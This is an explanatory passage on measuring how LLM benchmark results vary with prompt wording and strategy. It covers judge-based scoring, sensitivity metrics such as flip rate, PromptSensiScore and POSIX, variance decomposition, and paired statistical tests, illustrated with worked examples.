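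The difference was largest for Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 28 percentage points. When the judge scored the answers, the standard deviation was half a point and the average accuracy was 90%. The model could answer most of the questions under every template, including those where log-likelihood scoring had made it appear to be guessing.

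Rankings also became more stable. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates rank the models in the same order, around 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The table shows the average over all pairs of templates for the four open models. The last column comes from a separate check where people marked Gemma-2's answers.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, log-likelihood | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates |
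|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

With all seven models, the judge's figure for GPQA Diamond rises from 0.50 to 0.90. Adding models that are clearly stronger or weaker than the rest tends to raise a rank correlation, because their ranks rarely change. The 0.50 figure is therefore more relevant to someone choosing among open models of similar size.

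Older models showed the same pattern. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%. Hua and colleagues conclude that the variation had always come from the scoring, rather than from a real weakness that newer models had fixed. This makes the results from 2023 and 2024 look less alarming, but it doesn't show how much of the variation in those results was real, because they used their own templates and did not rescore the earlier replies.

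The multiple-choice results also don't show that a judge is necessary. When evaluators switch from log-likelihoods to a judge, they start scoring the text the model writes, and they also start using a language model to grade it. A good pattern matcher applied to the same text might have done nearly as well. The results on MATH, the competition mathematics benchmark, suggest this. The older method there was a symbolic check of written answers, and its average rank correlation was 0.96, the same as the judge's.

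### Flips that remain on hard questions

A judge that is too generous could produce stable scores, so Hua and colleagues had three students mark one model's answers by hand. The students marked its answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Their majority verdict agreed closely with the judge's on the multiple-choice questions. Agreement was weaker on NarrativeQA, where models answer questions about stories in their own words, but the students also agreed less with one another there.

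Correctness was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions overall, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that templates have a minimal effect on correctness. But it changed at least once for the other 27%, and for 48% of the questions on GPQA Diamond. People read the answers, so log-likelihood scoring or a rigid parser can't have caused those changes.

The criterion is strict, since a question counts as changed even if a model gets it right under 11 templates and wrong under only one. Even so, the changes are hard to dismiss, because GPT-4.1-mini's correctness changed on 32% of the sampled MATH questions, although average accuracy and rankings on MATH were very stable. Gains on some questions must largely have offset losses on others.

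Hua and colleagues' results therefore support a narrower conclusion than their title suggests. Poor scoring can greatly exaggerate how much average accuracy depends on the template, but individual answers still change with it, most often on the hardest of the multiple-choice benchmarks. This fits Zhuo and colleagues' earlier finding that answers change more when a model is unsure.

### From templates to strategies

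The 12 multiple-choice templates are all zero-shot, and none asks for written reasoning, so the study measured sensitivity to wording rather than strategy. Changing the strategy probably creates more opportunities for scoring errors, because a direct prompt may produce a single letter and a CoT prompt several paragraphs. It may also produce larger real differences, since a model that writes out its steps can correct an error or carry it forward.

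*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni et al., 2025) describes a trade-off in multiple-choice tests that makes prompt strategies hard to compare. Telling a model what form its answer must take makes the answer easier to extract, but the model may reason better when it can write freely. The paper also finds that traditional scoring methods often underestimate what models can do.

A CoT prompt could therefore help a model solve more problems and still get the lower score. Extraction failures make Manik and Wang's results harder to interpret for one model, Phi-4-Reasoning.

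### Judges have prompts too

An LLM judge is a language model with a prompt, so its verdicts may depend on how the evaluator words its instructions. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured this for 25 judges. They gave each judge the same item under two instructions with the same meaning, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", each followed by a request for YES or NO.

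A judge may also change its verdict when the instruction stays the same, so Bellibatlu and colleagues sent identical prompts twice and used the result as a baseline:

> cost of rewording = agreement between identical prompts − agreement between reworded prompts

Claude Haiku judged 250 factual statements. Its verdicts stayed the same when the prompt was repeated exactly, but 11 of them (4.4%) changed when the prompt was reworded.

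| Judge's task | Average cost of rewording, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 5.7 |
| Choose the response that people preferred | 4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 |

The rating scale accounts for much of the first figure. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the five ratings into "high" and "low", the cost fell to 7.4 points. They had decided to treat costs below 2 points as unimportant. After they allowed for the similarity between judges from the same vendor, only the costs for coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded that threshold.

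*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a larger effect in a much smaller test. Two judges compared pairs of responses to ten questions under two equivalent instructions, with 20 trials each. The preferred response changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question.

Judges can also bring back the extraction problem they were meant to solve, because a program still has to read the verdict. In *JudgeSense*, 22.4% of Claude Sonnet's outputs on the relevance task were malformed.

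These findings don't overturn Hua and colleagues' result. Their judge was given a reference answer and only had to decide whether the reply matched it, which is usually easier than rating coherence or checking a fact from memory. None of the four tasks in *JudgeSense* involves this kind of matching. Hua and colleagues also used the same judge instruction for all 12 templates within a benchmark. A different instruction might have raised or lowered all the scores together, without adding much variation between templates.

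A greater danger when comparing strategies is that the form of a reply may influence the judge. The judge might give credit to a long CoT reply that mentions the right option but never commits to it. *JudgeSense* doesn't measure this, because it changes the instruction and keeps the judged item the same. The students' marks provide some reassurance about short answers to zero-shot prompts, but they don't cover comparisons between direct answers and long reasoning.

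Small differences in stability also depend on the choice of judge. When Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, the results for most models barely changed. But the standard deviation for Gemini's own answers fell from 2.0 points to 0.5, a difference due entirely to the change of judge.

### When an unreadable answer is a real failure

Marking a correct answer wrong because of its format is a mistake when testing how much science or mathematics a model knows, but it may be the right decision if the model is part of a larger program. For example, an ordering system that expects a bare numeral can't place an order for chairs if the model explains its calculation and ends with "seventeen chairs", even though the answer is correct.

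Evaluators can separate the two kinds of failure by saving the replies and scoring them twice, once with the program that the deployed system will use and once with a judge or a person. In this invented example, a team tests two strategies on 100 questions:

| Strategy | Correct according to a careful reader | Correct and readable by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 80 | 78 |
| CoT | 86 | 70 |

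If the program never accepts a wrong answer, its score is the product of two rates:

> accuracy in the program = share correct × share of correct replies that the program can read

The product is about 0.70 for CoT (0.86 × 0.81) and 0.78 for zero-shot (0.80 × 0.975). CoT is 6 points better at solving the problems but 8 points worse in the product, and a single score would show only one of these differences.

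The team might recover most of the 16 unreadable CoT answers by improving the parser or asking for the result on a separate last line, although a new instruction changes the prompt and requires another test. Neither fix would help with the 14 questions that the model got wrong. If people will read the replies themselves, as in a chat product, the first column is the better guide and the team may not need either fix.

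## Measures of sensitivity to the prompt

Scoring produces a grid with one row for each question and one column for each prompt. Each cell holds an answer and a mark, 1 for right or 0 for wrong. Measures of sensitivity reduce this grid to one number, and they differ mainly in when they average over questions. Some average each column first to get each prompt's accuracy, then compare the accuracies. Others compare the cells within each row first, then average the results over questions. Gains on some questions can cancel losses on others in a column average, so the two approaches can give very different results for the same model.

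In the formulas below, N is the number of questions and K is the number of prompts. The mark on question i under prompt p is yᵢₚ, and Aₚ is the accuracy of prompt p. The formulas apply whether the prompts are templates of one strategy or different strategies, but measuring strategy sensitivity requires more than one strategy.

### Measures computed from accuracy

The range is the simplest measure:

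> range = highest Aₚ − lowest Aₚ

Measuring the gap in accuracy between the best and worst prompts requires labelled questions and one accuracy per prompt. Because the gap depends on only two prompts, a single unusual one can determine it. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) tested nine open models with ten prompts, some of which asked for reasoning. One prompt told the model to reply with only a single letter, and accuracy dropped sharply for every model on two multiple-choice datasets. The researchers left that prompt out of their further analysis to avoid exaggerated claims. Accuracy probably dropped because the prompt left the models no room for written steps. If so, excluding it removed a real effect of strategy. Across the remaining prompts, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, still varied by 1.3 to 15.2 percentage points, depending on the model.

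Adding prompts can widen the range but never narrow it, so ranges are comparable only when they come from the same set of prompts. The range also depends on the kind of change made to the prompt. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions without changing their meaning. Claude Opus 4.5's range averaged 6.49 points for changes to words, such as typing errors, and 0.44 points for paraphrases.

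The standard deviation uses every prompt:

> standard deviation = √[(1/K) × Σ(Aₚ − Ā)²]

Ā is the average accuracy over the prompts. If nine prompts score 80% and one scores 60%, the range is 20 points and the standard deviation is 6. If five score 80% and five score 60%, the range is still 20 but the standard deviation is 10. With only three strategies, listing the three accuracies is clearer.

Mizrahi and colleagues used the standard deviation to check whether a benchmark's own template was representative. They called the result divergence:

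> divergence = (accuracy with the original template − Ā) / standard deviation

In 7 of 10 simple word tasks, Alpaca-13B's accuracy with the original template was more than one standard deviation above its average across paraphrases. Anyone who tested the model only with that template would have overestimated its accuracy with other wordings.

#### The worst prompt

A deployer who can't control what users type may care most about the worst case. It has two definitions, which are easy to confuse:

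> accuracy of the worst prompt = lowest Aₚ
>
> accuracy with the worst prompt for each question = (1/N) × Σ (lowest yᵢₚ for question i)

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) used the per-question version in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*. They took user requests from an existing benchmark, used GPT-4 to write ten paraphrases of each, and checked and revised the paraphrases by hand. Because these requests have no single right answer, a GPT-4 model compared each reply with a reference reply, and the score was the estimated probability that the reply was better. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 32.23% on the original requests. It scored 9.38% when the researchers used the worst-scoring of the eleven versions of each request, and 54.86% when they used the best-scoring.

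These models are now old, but the definition is still useful. The 9.38% is the score for a user who happened to choose the worst wording for every question, not the score for any one style of prompt. A per-question minimum is also lowered by every other source of bad luck, including inconsistent judging, and it can fall but never rise as the evaluator adds paraphrases. It is therefore a pessimistic lower bound, whereas the accuracy of the worst prompt is what a team would get by choosing one bad template and keeping it.

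#### Rank correlation

If a new prompt lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount, it doesn't affect the choice between them. Rank correlation measures whether the order of the models changes. For two prompts and n models with no ties, Spearman's coefficient is

> ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n × (n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a model's ranks under the two prompts. Romanou and colleagues found that a single type of change to the prompt altered the order of six open models in 63% of cases. That figure counts even the smallest reordering. If two neighbours among six models swap places, ρ is still 0.94. Without solved examples, the average correlation with the original order was 0.87 to 0.91 when they split words or put spaces around punctuation, and only 0.63 to 0.67 when they padded the prompt with quotation marks or new lines.

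Kendall's τ compares the models two at a time. P is the number of pairs that both prompts put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. T and U are the pairs tied under only the first or only the second prompt:

> τ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + T) × (P + Q + U)]

In 15 of the 25 tasks for which Mizrahi and colleagues generated paraphrases automatically, they found a pair of paraphrases whose model rankings had a negative τ, meaning that most pairs of models switched order. These are extreme cases, since each task had well over a hundred paraphrases to choose from.

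Kendall's W summarizes the agreement among any number of prompts. If m prompts each rank n models, and Rᵢ is the sum of the ranks that model i receives, then

> W = 12 × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / [m² × (n³ − n)]

Suppose zero-shot and one-shot prompts both rank three models A, B, C, while a CoT prompt ranks them B, A, C. The rank sums are 4, 5 and 9. Their squared differences from the average of 6 add up to 14, so Kendall's W is 12 × 14 / (9 × 24), or 0.78. Identical rankings would give 1. Mizrahi and colleagues found W between 0.27 and 0.54 on the simple word tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on BIG-Bench Hard.

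Cao and colleagues reversed the calculation, ranking the prompts by how well they worked for each model. The average W for seven models was only 0.24, so a paraphrase that worked badly for one model often worked well for another. Agreement was higher within the Llama family, with a W of 0.44.

All three coefficients need results from several models, and none reflects the size of the gaps between the models' scores. Two models half a point apart may swap places under almost any change to the prompt, and that swap lowers the correlation as much as one between models that were far apart.

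### Ten questions and three strategies

Suppose a model answers ten questions under three strategies, with these results:

| Questions | Zero-shot | One-shot | CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | right | wrong | right |
| 4–6 | right | right | wrong |
| 7 | right | right | right |
| 8–10 | wrong | right | right |
| **Accuracy** | **70%** | **70%** | **70%** |

All three strategies have the same accuracy, so the range and the standard deviation are both zero. But the model gets only question 7 right under all three. It gets each of the other nine wrong under exactly one strategy, so whether a user gets a right answer to one of them depends on which strategy the prompt uses.

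Real results are less extreme, but they also show similar accuracy across prompts despite differing answers. Nalbandyan and colleagues found that the accuracy of Mistral Large on competition mathematics varied by no more than 3.2 points across their prompts. But only 69.7% of pairs of answers to the same question agreed, and at least eight answers were equivalent on only 60% of the questions.

### Measures computed from answers

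The flip rate compares two prompts:

> flip rate = questions with a different answer / N

A team can calculate this measure without knowing the right answers, so it can use unlabelled requests from its own users. The team does need a reliable way to extract the answer from each reply. Nalbandyan and colleagues compared extracted answers rather than whole replies, and used a symbolic check for mathematics.

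When the right answers are available, the evaluator can divide flips into gains (wrong to right), losses (right to wrong) and moves from one wrong answer to another:

> flip rate = (gains + losses + wrong-to-wrong moves) / N
>
> change in accuracy = (gains − losses) / N

In the ten-question example, going from zero-shot to one-shot produces three gains and three losses, so the flip rate is 60% but accuracy does not change.

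A flip rate alone counts improvements as instability. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, criticize it for this reason in tests where a user disputes a model's answer. One model they tested reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers, and a single flip rate does not distinguish the two. The same objection applies to prompting strategies. CoT has the same flip rate whether it corrects 20 answers and spoils none or spoils 20 and corrects none. Reporting gains and losses separately shows the difference.

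#### More than two prompts

With three or more prompts, there are two common ways to extend the flip rate. Qin and colleagues use output consistency, the share of questions on which all the prompts produce the same answer. Nalbandyan and colleagues use the consistency rate, which compares answers two at a time:

> consistency rate = average over questions of (matching pairs of answers / all pairs of answers)

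Suppose ten prompts for one question produce nine answers of "B" and one of "C". Of the 45 possible pairs of answers, 36 match, a rate of 80%. If the answers to another question split five and five, only 20 pairs match, or 44%. Output consistency rates both questions as equally inconsistent, and it can fall but never rise as prompts are added. The pairwise average doesn't have this bias, so it is better for comparing studies with different numbers of prompts.

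Neither measure can separate the effect of the prompt from run-to-run variation. When Nalbandyan and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and let the model pick tokens partly at random, only 83.3% of pairs of Llama 3.1 405B's answers on MMLU-Pro matched. An evaluator who samples answers this way has to repeat each prompt to find out how many answers would change even if the prompt stayed the same.

#### PromptSensiScore

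Zhuo and colleagues also compare prompts two at a time, but they compare marks instead of answers. For each question:

> Sᵢ = Σ |yᵢₚ − yᵢᵣ| / [K × (K − 1) / 2]

The sum covers every pair of prompts p and r, and PromptSensiScore is the average of Sᵢ over the questions. On question 1 in the example above, the marks are 1, 0 and 1. Two of the three pairs differ, so S₁ is 0.67. S₇ is 0, and PromptSensiScore over all ten questions is 0.60.

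Zhuo and colleagues regard a score below 0.1 as a sign of high robustness. The highest possible score depends on the number of prompts. With 12 templates, a question can score at most 0.55, when six answers are right and six are wrong, so 0.5 is close to the worst possible result. The measure also works with quality scores between 0 and 1, so it suits open-ended tasks. It requires reference answers or a judge, and it does not detect changes from one wrong answer to another.

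#### POSIX

Chatterjee and colleagues argue that a model may be sensitive to the prompt even when its answer stays the same, because the probability of that answer may have changed. Their index, POSIX, takes the reply that the model gave to one prompt and measures how much less or more probable the same reply is under another. For one question, with xₚ as a prompt and rₚ as the reply to it:

> ψ = [1 / (K × (K − 1))] × Σ (1 / length of rₚ) × |ln [P(rₚ given xᵣ) / P(rₚ given xₚ)]|

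The sum covers every ordered pair of different prompts, and the length is in tokens. POSIX is the average of ψ over the questions.

Suppose two prompts both produce the one-token reply "B", with probability 0.9 under one and 0.6 under the other. Each term is |ln(0.6/0.9)|, or 0.41, so ψ is 0.41 even though the answer is the same. Raising e to the power of POSIX gives the typical factor by which a token's probability changes, in this case 1.5. When Chatterjee and colleagues varied the template on MMLU, Mistral-7B had a POSIX of 1.22 (a factor of 3.4) without solved examples and 0.20 (a factor of 1.2) with one. The POSIX of the instruction-tuned version fell only from 1.46 to 1.39.

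POSIX can be computed without reference answers, and it can compare replies of any length. But it requires the probability of a given reply, which a service that returns only text can't supply. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of prompts per question. With the 21 versions of each question that Chatterjee and colleagues used, a test of 1,000 questions involves 420,000 comparisons.

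POSIX is poorly suited to comparing direct answers with CoT. A prompt that demands only a number makes a paragraph of working very improbable, and a prompt that asks for working makes a bare "17" improbable. POSIX would probably be high even if both replies gave the right total, because the prompts ask for different forms of reply. Comparing the extracted answers makes more sense for strategies.

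### Entropy across prompts

Errica and colleagues designed their two measures for classification, where every answer is one of C labels. The evaluator collects a model's answers to one question under all the prompts and works out the share of each label, p(c). Sensitivity is the entropy of those shares, a standard measure of how spread out they are, divided by its largest possible value:

> sensitivity = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c) / ln C

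Take a question with four possible labels and the answers A, A and B under three prompts. The shares are 2/3 and 1/3:

> −(2/3 × ln 2/3 + 1/3 × ln 1/3) = 0.270 + 0.366 = 0.637
>
> 0.637 / ln 4 = 0.637 / 1.386 = 0.46

Three identical answers would score 0. A score of 1 would require the answers to spread evenly over all four labels, which is impossible with three prompts. The score depends on the number of labels. The same answers, A, A and B, score 0.92 with two possible labels and 0.24 with 14, so it's risky to compare average sensitivities between datasets.

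The table shows the main measures for the ten questions, supposing that each has four options.

| Measure | Needs right answers? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Range or standard deviation of accuracy | yes | 0 |
| Accuracy of the worst strategy | yes | 70% |
| Accuracy with the worst strategy for each question | yes | 10% |
| Average flip rate between two strategies | no | 60% |
| PromptSensiScore | yes | 0.60 |
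| Entropy-based sensitivity | no | 0.41 |

Errica and colleagues' second measure, consistency, has nothing to do with the consistency rate in *SCORE*. It compares two different questions with the same right label. If p(c) and q(c) are the shares of each label for the two questions, then

> consistency = 1 − ½ × Σ |p(c) − q(c)|

If one question gets A two thirds of the time and B one third, and another question in the same class gets the reverse, their consistency is 0.67. The evaluator needs the right answers to know which questions are in the same class. According to Errica and colleagues, high sensitivity with high consistency suggests that rewording causes the same mistakes throughout a class, which a better prompt might prevent. If sensitivity is high but consistency is low, the same rewording causes different mistakes on different questions, and the fault may lie with the model.

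#### The 2024 experiment

Errica and colleagues applied both measures to Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, using five classification datasets and three prompting strategies. The simple prompt contained a task description and a list of labels, the detailed prompt also explained each label, and the "1-shot" prompt included one solved example per label, or 14 examples for DBPedia. They wrote 30 versions of the task description for each dataset and used them with every strategy.

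The table gives the results for Llama 3. F1 here means micro-F1, which equals accuracy when each question has one right label and gets one answer.

| Dataset | Sensitivity, simple prompt | Sensitivity, 1-shot | F1, simple prompt | F1, 1-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.157 | 0.048 | 0.569 | 0.818 |
| TREC (what kind of answer does a question need?) | 0.127 | 0.095 | 0.848 | 0.846 |
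| CB (does a text support or contradict a claim?) | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.920 | 0.936 |
| Web of Science (which field is a text from?) | 0.043 | 0.030 | 0.627 | 0.580 |
| DBPedia (topic of a text) | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.948 | 0.827 |

On RTE, the examples made the model much more stable and much more accurate. Mixtral's sensitivity on RTE fell by about as much, from 0.195 to 0.046, but its F1 rose only from 0.814 to 0.847. Llama 3 became more stable but no more accurate on TREC, more stable but less accurate on Web of Science, and less stable and less accurate on DBPedia. A fall in sensitivity therefore does not reliably predict how accuracy will change.

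Each sensitivity figure comes from 30 wordings within one strategy, so it measures sensitivity to wording. To measure sensitivity to strategy with the same formula, an evaluator would pool the answers from different strategies for each question.

#### Using sensitivity to repair a prompt

Scoring each question's sensitivity helps to find faults as well as to compare models. Errica and colleagues sorted the TREC questions by Llama 3's sensitivity and found that the top ten all concerned dates, such as "When did the Hindenberg crash?" The dataset puts such questions in the class "Number", which isn't obvious from the label alone. The researchers added one sentence to the simple prompt: "Note that questions about dates count as elements of class Number."

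The average sensitivity of the ten questions fell from 0.61 to 0.21, and correct answers across the 30 wordings rose from 152 to 259 out of 300. A question about the year of Kennedy's election remained difficult, with correct answers rising only from 10 to 15 out of 30. Errica and colleagues report the effect only on the ten questions that had suggested the new sentence. Without results from a held-out set, it's unclear whether the sentence led the model to mislabel other questions as "Number".

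Their consistency measure revealed a different fault, in how the model answered a group of five questions from the class "Entity", three of them about colours. The model got "What color is indigo?" wrong under all 30 wordings. After a similar note about colours, it got all three colour questions right every time. The other two questions, about barometers and twins, had the same number of right answers as before. They serve as a rough control, and suggest that the note corrected the specific misunderstanding without affecting unrelated questions.

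### Stable but wrong

A model that gives the same wrong label under every prompt has a sensitivity, flip rate and PromptSensiScore of zero, and a consistency rate of 100%. Errica and colleagues point out that a classifier that predicts the same label for every question would appear perfectly insensitive and consistent.

This can distort comparisons between real models. Suppose a weak model gets 60 of 100 questions wrong under every prompt and gets the other 40 right under half the prompts. A stronger model gets 60 questions right under every prompt and also gets the other 40 right under half the prompts. The two get identical sensitivity scores, although the weak model's average accuracy is 20% and the stronger model's is 80%.

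Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, reduces the problem by leaving out questions that a model never answers correctly. The measure starts with the variance of the marks on each question:

> local variance of question i = (1/K) × Σ(yᵢₚ − ȳᵢ)²

Here ȳᵢ is the average mark on question i over the prompts. Conditional local variance averages the variance over only the questions that the model gets right under at least one prompt. For both models in the example, the ordinary average is 0.10, because 40 questions have a variance of 0.25 and the others have none. The conditional average is still 0.10 for the stronger model but 0.25 for the weaker one, because the weaker model's marks vary across prompts on every question it ever gets right.

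The condition is less helpful when the right answer is easy to guess. A model that guesses independently among four options under each of 15 prompts has a 99% chance of being right at least once, so almost every question would count as solvable. A simpler safeguard is to report accuracy beside any measure of stability. Ways of combining the two come later.

### Template, question and interaction

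A variance split shows what kind of variation a grid contains. It divides the variation among the marks into three parts:

> mark = overall average + question effect + template effect + interaction

The question effect is large when some questions are easy and others hard, whichever template is used. The template effect is large when one template is better or worse than the others across the whole dataset. The interaction is the remaining variation, and it is large when different templates suit different questions. In a test of strategies, each strategy takes the place of a template.

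The average mark over the ten questions is 0.7, so the total variance of the marks is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The average mark is 2/3 on nine questions and 1 on question 7, which gives a question variance of 0.01. All three strategies average 0.7, so the strategy effect is zero. The remaining 0.20, or 95% of the total, is interaction. If the model instead got every question right under zero-shot and one-shot and every question wrong under CoT, all the variance would come from the strategy, and dropping CoT would remove it. Choosing a different strategy doesn't help in the original example, because each strategy fails on some questions that another gets right.

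#### How large the interaction is

Sadrieh argues that interaction of this kind is the main source of prompt sensitivity. The thesis estimates it from two spans rather than from variances. The local span is the gap between the best and worst scores on each question, averaged over the questions. The global span is the gap between the best and worst templates on the whole dataset. For accuracy, the global span is the same as the range.

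> interaction fraction = 1 − global span / local span

The fraction is 0 if the same templates are best and worst on every question. In the ten-question example, the local span is 0.9 and the global span is 0, so the fraction is 1.

Sadrieh trained four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in several ways and tested them on 11 datasets, each with 5 to 15 templates. The interaction fraction averaged 54%, so comparing the best and worst templates would have missed more than half of the variation on a typical question. The fraction exceeded 70% on ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and on WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It was only 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion dataset where a few templates did badly on nearly every question.

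The 54% is a share of the range between extremes, and the interaction's share of the variance could be higher or lower. The scores came mainly from Rouge-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the reply in the same order, so part of the variation may be in phrasing rather than correctness. The share fell from 66% in the smaller Qwen model to 41% in the larger one, and from 57% to 53% in Llama, so the 54% figure may not apply to much larger models.

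#### Why published shares disagree

Romanou and colleagues split the total variance into variance between questions and variance within them, and call the within-question share "brittleness". The within-question variance includes both the template effect and the interaction. When marks are 0 or 1, it carries the same information as PromptSensiScore. With three prompts, PromptSensiScore is exactly three times as large, as in the example, where the two are 0.60 and 0.20. Brittleness was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each prompt was run only once, so these shares also include any run-to-run variation.

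Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reports a far smaller effect on MMLU. Everything involving the prompt accounted for 2.7% of the variance, compared with more than half on the same benchmark in *Brittlebench*. The prompts differed, since Messing used four wordings with a fixed answer format, while Romanou and colleagues also introduced typing errors and deleted words. The two figures also describe different quantities. Messing's is a share of the uncertainty in a model's average score. Ignoring repeated runs and differences between models, that uncertainty is

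> variance of the average score = question variance / N + template variance / K + interaction variance / (N × K)

With 1,000 questions and four templates, the formula divides the interaction by 4,000, so it has almost no effect on the average score. However, a user who asks only one question gets its full effect.

The split also depends on what is scored. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase and Gonnermann-Müller (2026) found that prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in how original a model's ideas were, but only 4% of the variance in fluency, which in creativity tests usually means the number of ideas. Repeated sampling from the same model accounted for 11% of the variance in originality and 34% of the variance in fluency. A study of fluency with one run per prompt could easily mistake that random variation for an effect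 of the prompt.

#### Applying the split to strategies

An evaluator has to send each prompt more than once to separate interaction from run-to-run variation, but repeating a single prompt is no substitute for trying others. Kishore (2026) shows this in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* with simulated ratings of 120 pieces of writing. Repeated runs with one model and one prompt agreed closely, with coefficients of 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. The coefficient for how well a single rating would generalize to other acceptable prompts and models was only 0.74.

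Estimating variance components precisely also requires more than a few prompts. In Kishore's example, four prompts gave an estimated prompt variance of 0.053, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings. A test of zero-shot, one-shot and CoT prompts has only three strategies, and adding another strategy is harder than writing another paraphrase.

Strategies also don't fit the usual assumption behind the template effect, that the templates are a random sample of equally acceptable wordings. Messing advises treating a switch between direct and CoT prompting as a separate factor, because it may change how answers are extracted or even what the test measures. The evaluator then writes several templates for each strategy, sends each one more than once, and reports each strategy's accuracy separately. The spread among templates of the same strategy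 measures wording sensitivity, and the evaluator can check whether the gap between strategies is larger than that spread.

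## Telling a real prompt effect from chance

Two equally good strategies will rarely get the same score, because any test contains only some of the questions an evaluator could have asked. A model's score on N questions will typically miss its true accuracy by about one standard error:

> standard error = √[accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / N]

Manik and Wang's arithmetic test has 238 questions. At 75% accuracy, the standard error on a test of that size is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 238), or 2.8 percentage points.

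Suppose an evaluator tests three strategies that all have a true accuracy of 75%, each on a separate set of 238 questions. The range of three independent draws from a bell curve averages 1.69 standard errors, so the highest and lowest scores will be about 4.8 points apart on average. With ten equally accurate strategies, the average gap is 8.6 points. The highest of several scores also tends to overstate the true accuracy of that strategy.

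### The same questions for every strategy

Giving every strategy the same questions removes much of this luck. If the test happens to contain many hard questions, all the strategies lose marks on them and the gap between the strategies hardly moves. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, expresses the benefit as a smaller variance:

> variance of the gap = variance of score A + variance of score B − 2 × covariance of the scores

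The covariance is high when both strategies succeed and fail on the same questions. With right-or-wrong marks, only the gains and losses contribute to the gap. When the two are about equal in number, its standard error is roughly

> standard error of the gap = √(gains + losses) / N

If two strategies each score 75% on separate sets of 238 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 4.0 points. If both are tested on the same 238 questions and 24 are answered correctly under only one strategy, the standard error falls to √24 / 238, or 2.1 points. With 60 such questions, it is 3.3 points. Using the same questions therefore helps most when the two strategies get mostly the same ones right.

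Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. For one run per strategy with right-or-wrong marks, it reduces to approximately

> N = 7.85 × share of marks that change / gap²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. Detecting a gap of 3 points takes about 870 questions if 10% of marks change, and about 1,740 if 20% do. With 238 questions and 20% of marks changing, the evaluator can reliably detect only gaps of about 8 points or more.

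### Paired tests

McNemar's test leaves out every question on which the two strategies get the same mark. If the strategies are equally good, each remaining question is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. Suppose CoT produces 20 gains and 10 losses compared with zero-shot on 238 questions, an improvement of 4.2 points. Thirty coin tosses split at least that unevenly about 10% of the time. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme when there is no real difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%. If the evaluator compared only the two accuracies, without pairing the answers by question, the p-value would be about 28%.

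Gemma-4-26B-A4B's drop of 27 GSM8K problems is statistically significant under McNemar's test, however many answers switched between right and wrong. The model got 49 problems wrong under the zero-shot prompt, so with the other prompt it can have gained at most 49 and lost at most 76. Even with that many changes, the p-value would be about 1.6%. An evaluator who chose this gap because it was the largest of many would need stronger evidence.

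A permutation test uses the same reasoning but works with any kind of score. If two strategies are interchangeable, swapping their marks on a question should make no difference. A program randomly makes these swaps, recalculates the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffled gaps at least as large as the real one. With three strategies, the program can shuffle the three marks on each question and use the range instead of the gap.

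Shuffling prompts between groups can show that a seemingly large effect is no larger than chance would produce. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) classified judge prompts by six features, such as length and the role they gave the judge, and measured how much of the variation in agreement between judges each feature explained. The features explained between 26% and 48%, but random groupings of the same paraphrases explained just as much on average. With only five paraphrases in a group, almost any way of sorting them will seem to explain much of the variation.

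### Repeated runs

Averaging scores over several runs of the same prompt reduces run-to-run variation, but not the variation that comes from which questions are in the test. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates how much it helps to average runs and to pair results, meaning to compare them question by question, on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two typical models at around 50% accuracy, a gap must reach 11 points to be significant if the evaluator runs each model once and doesn't pair the results. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers the threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

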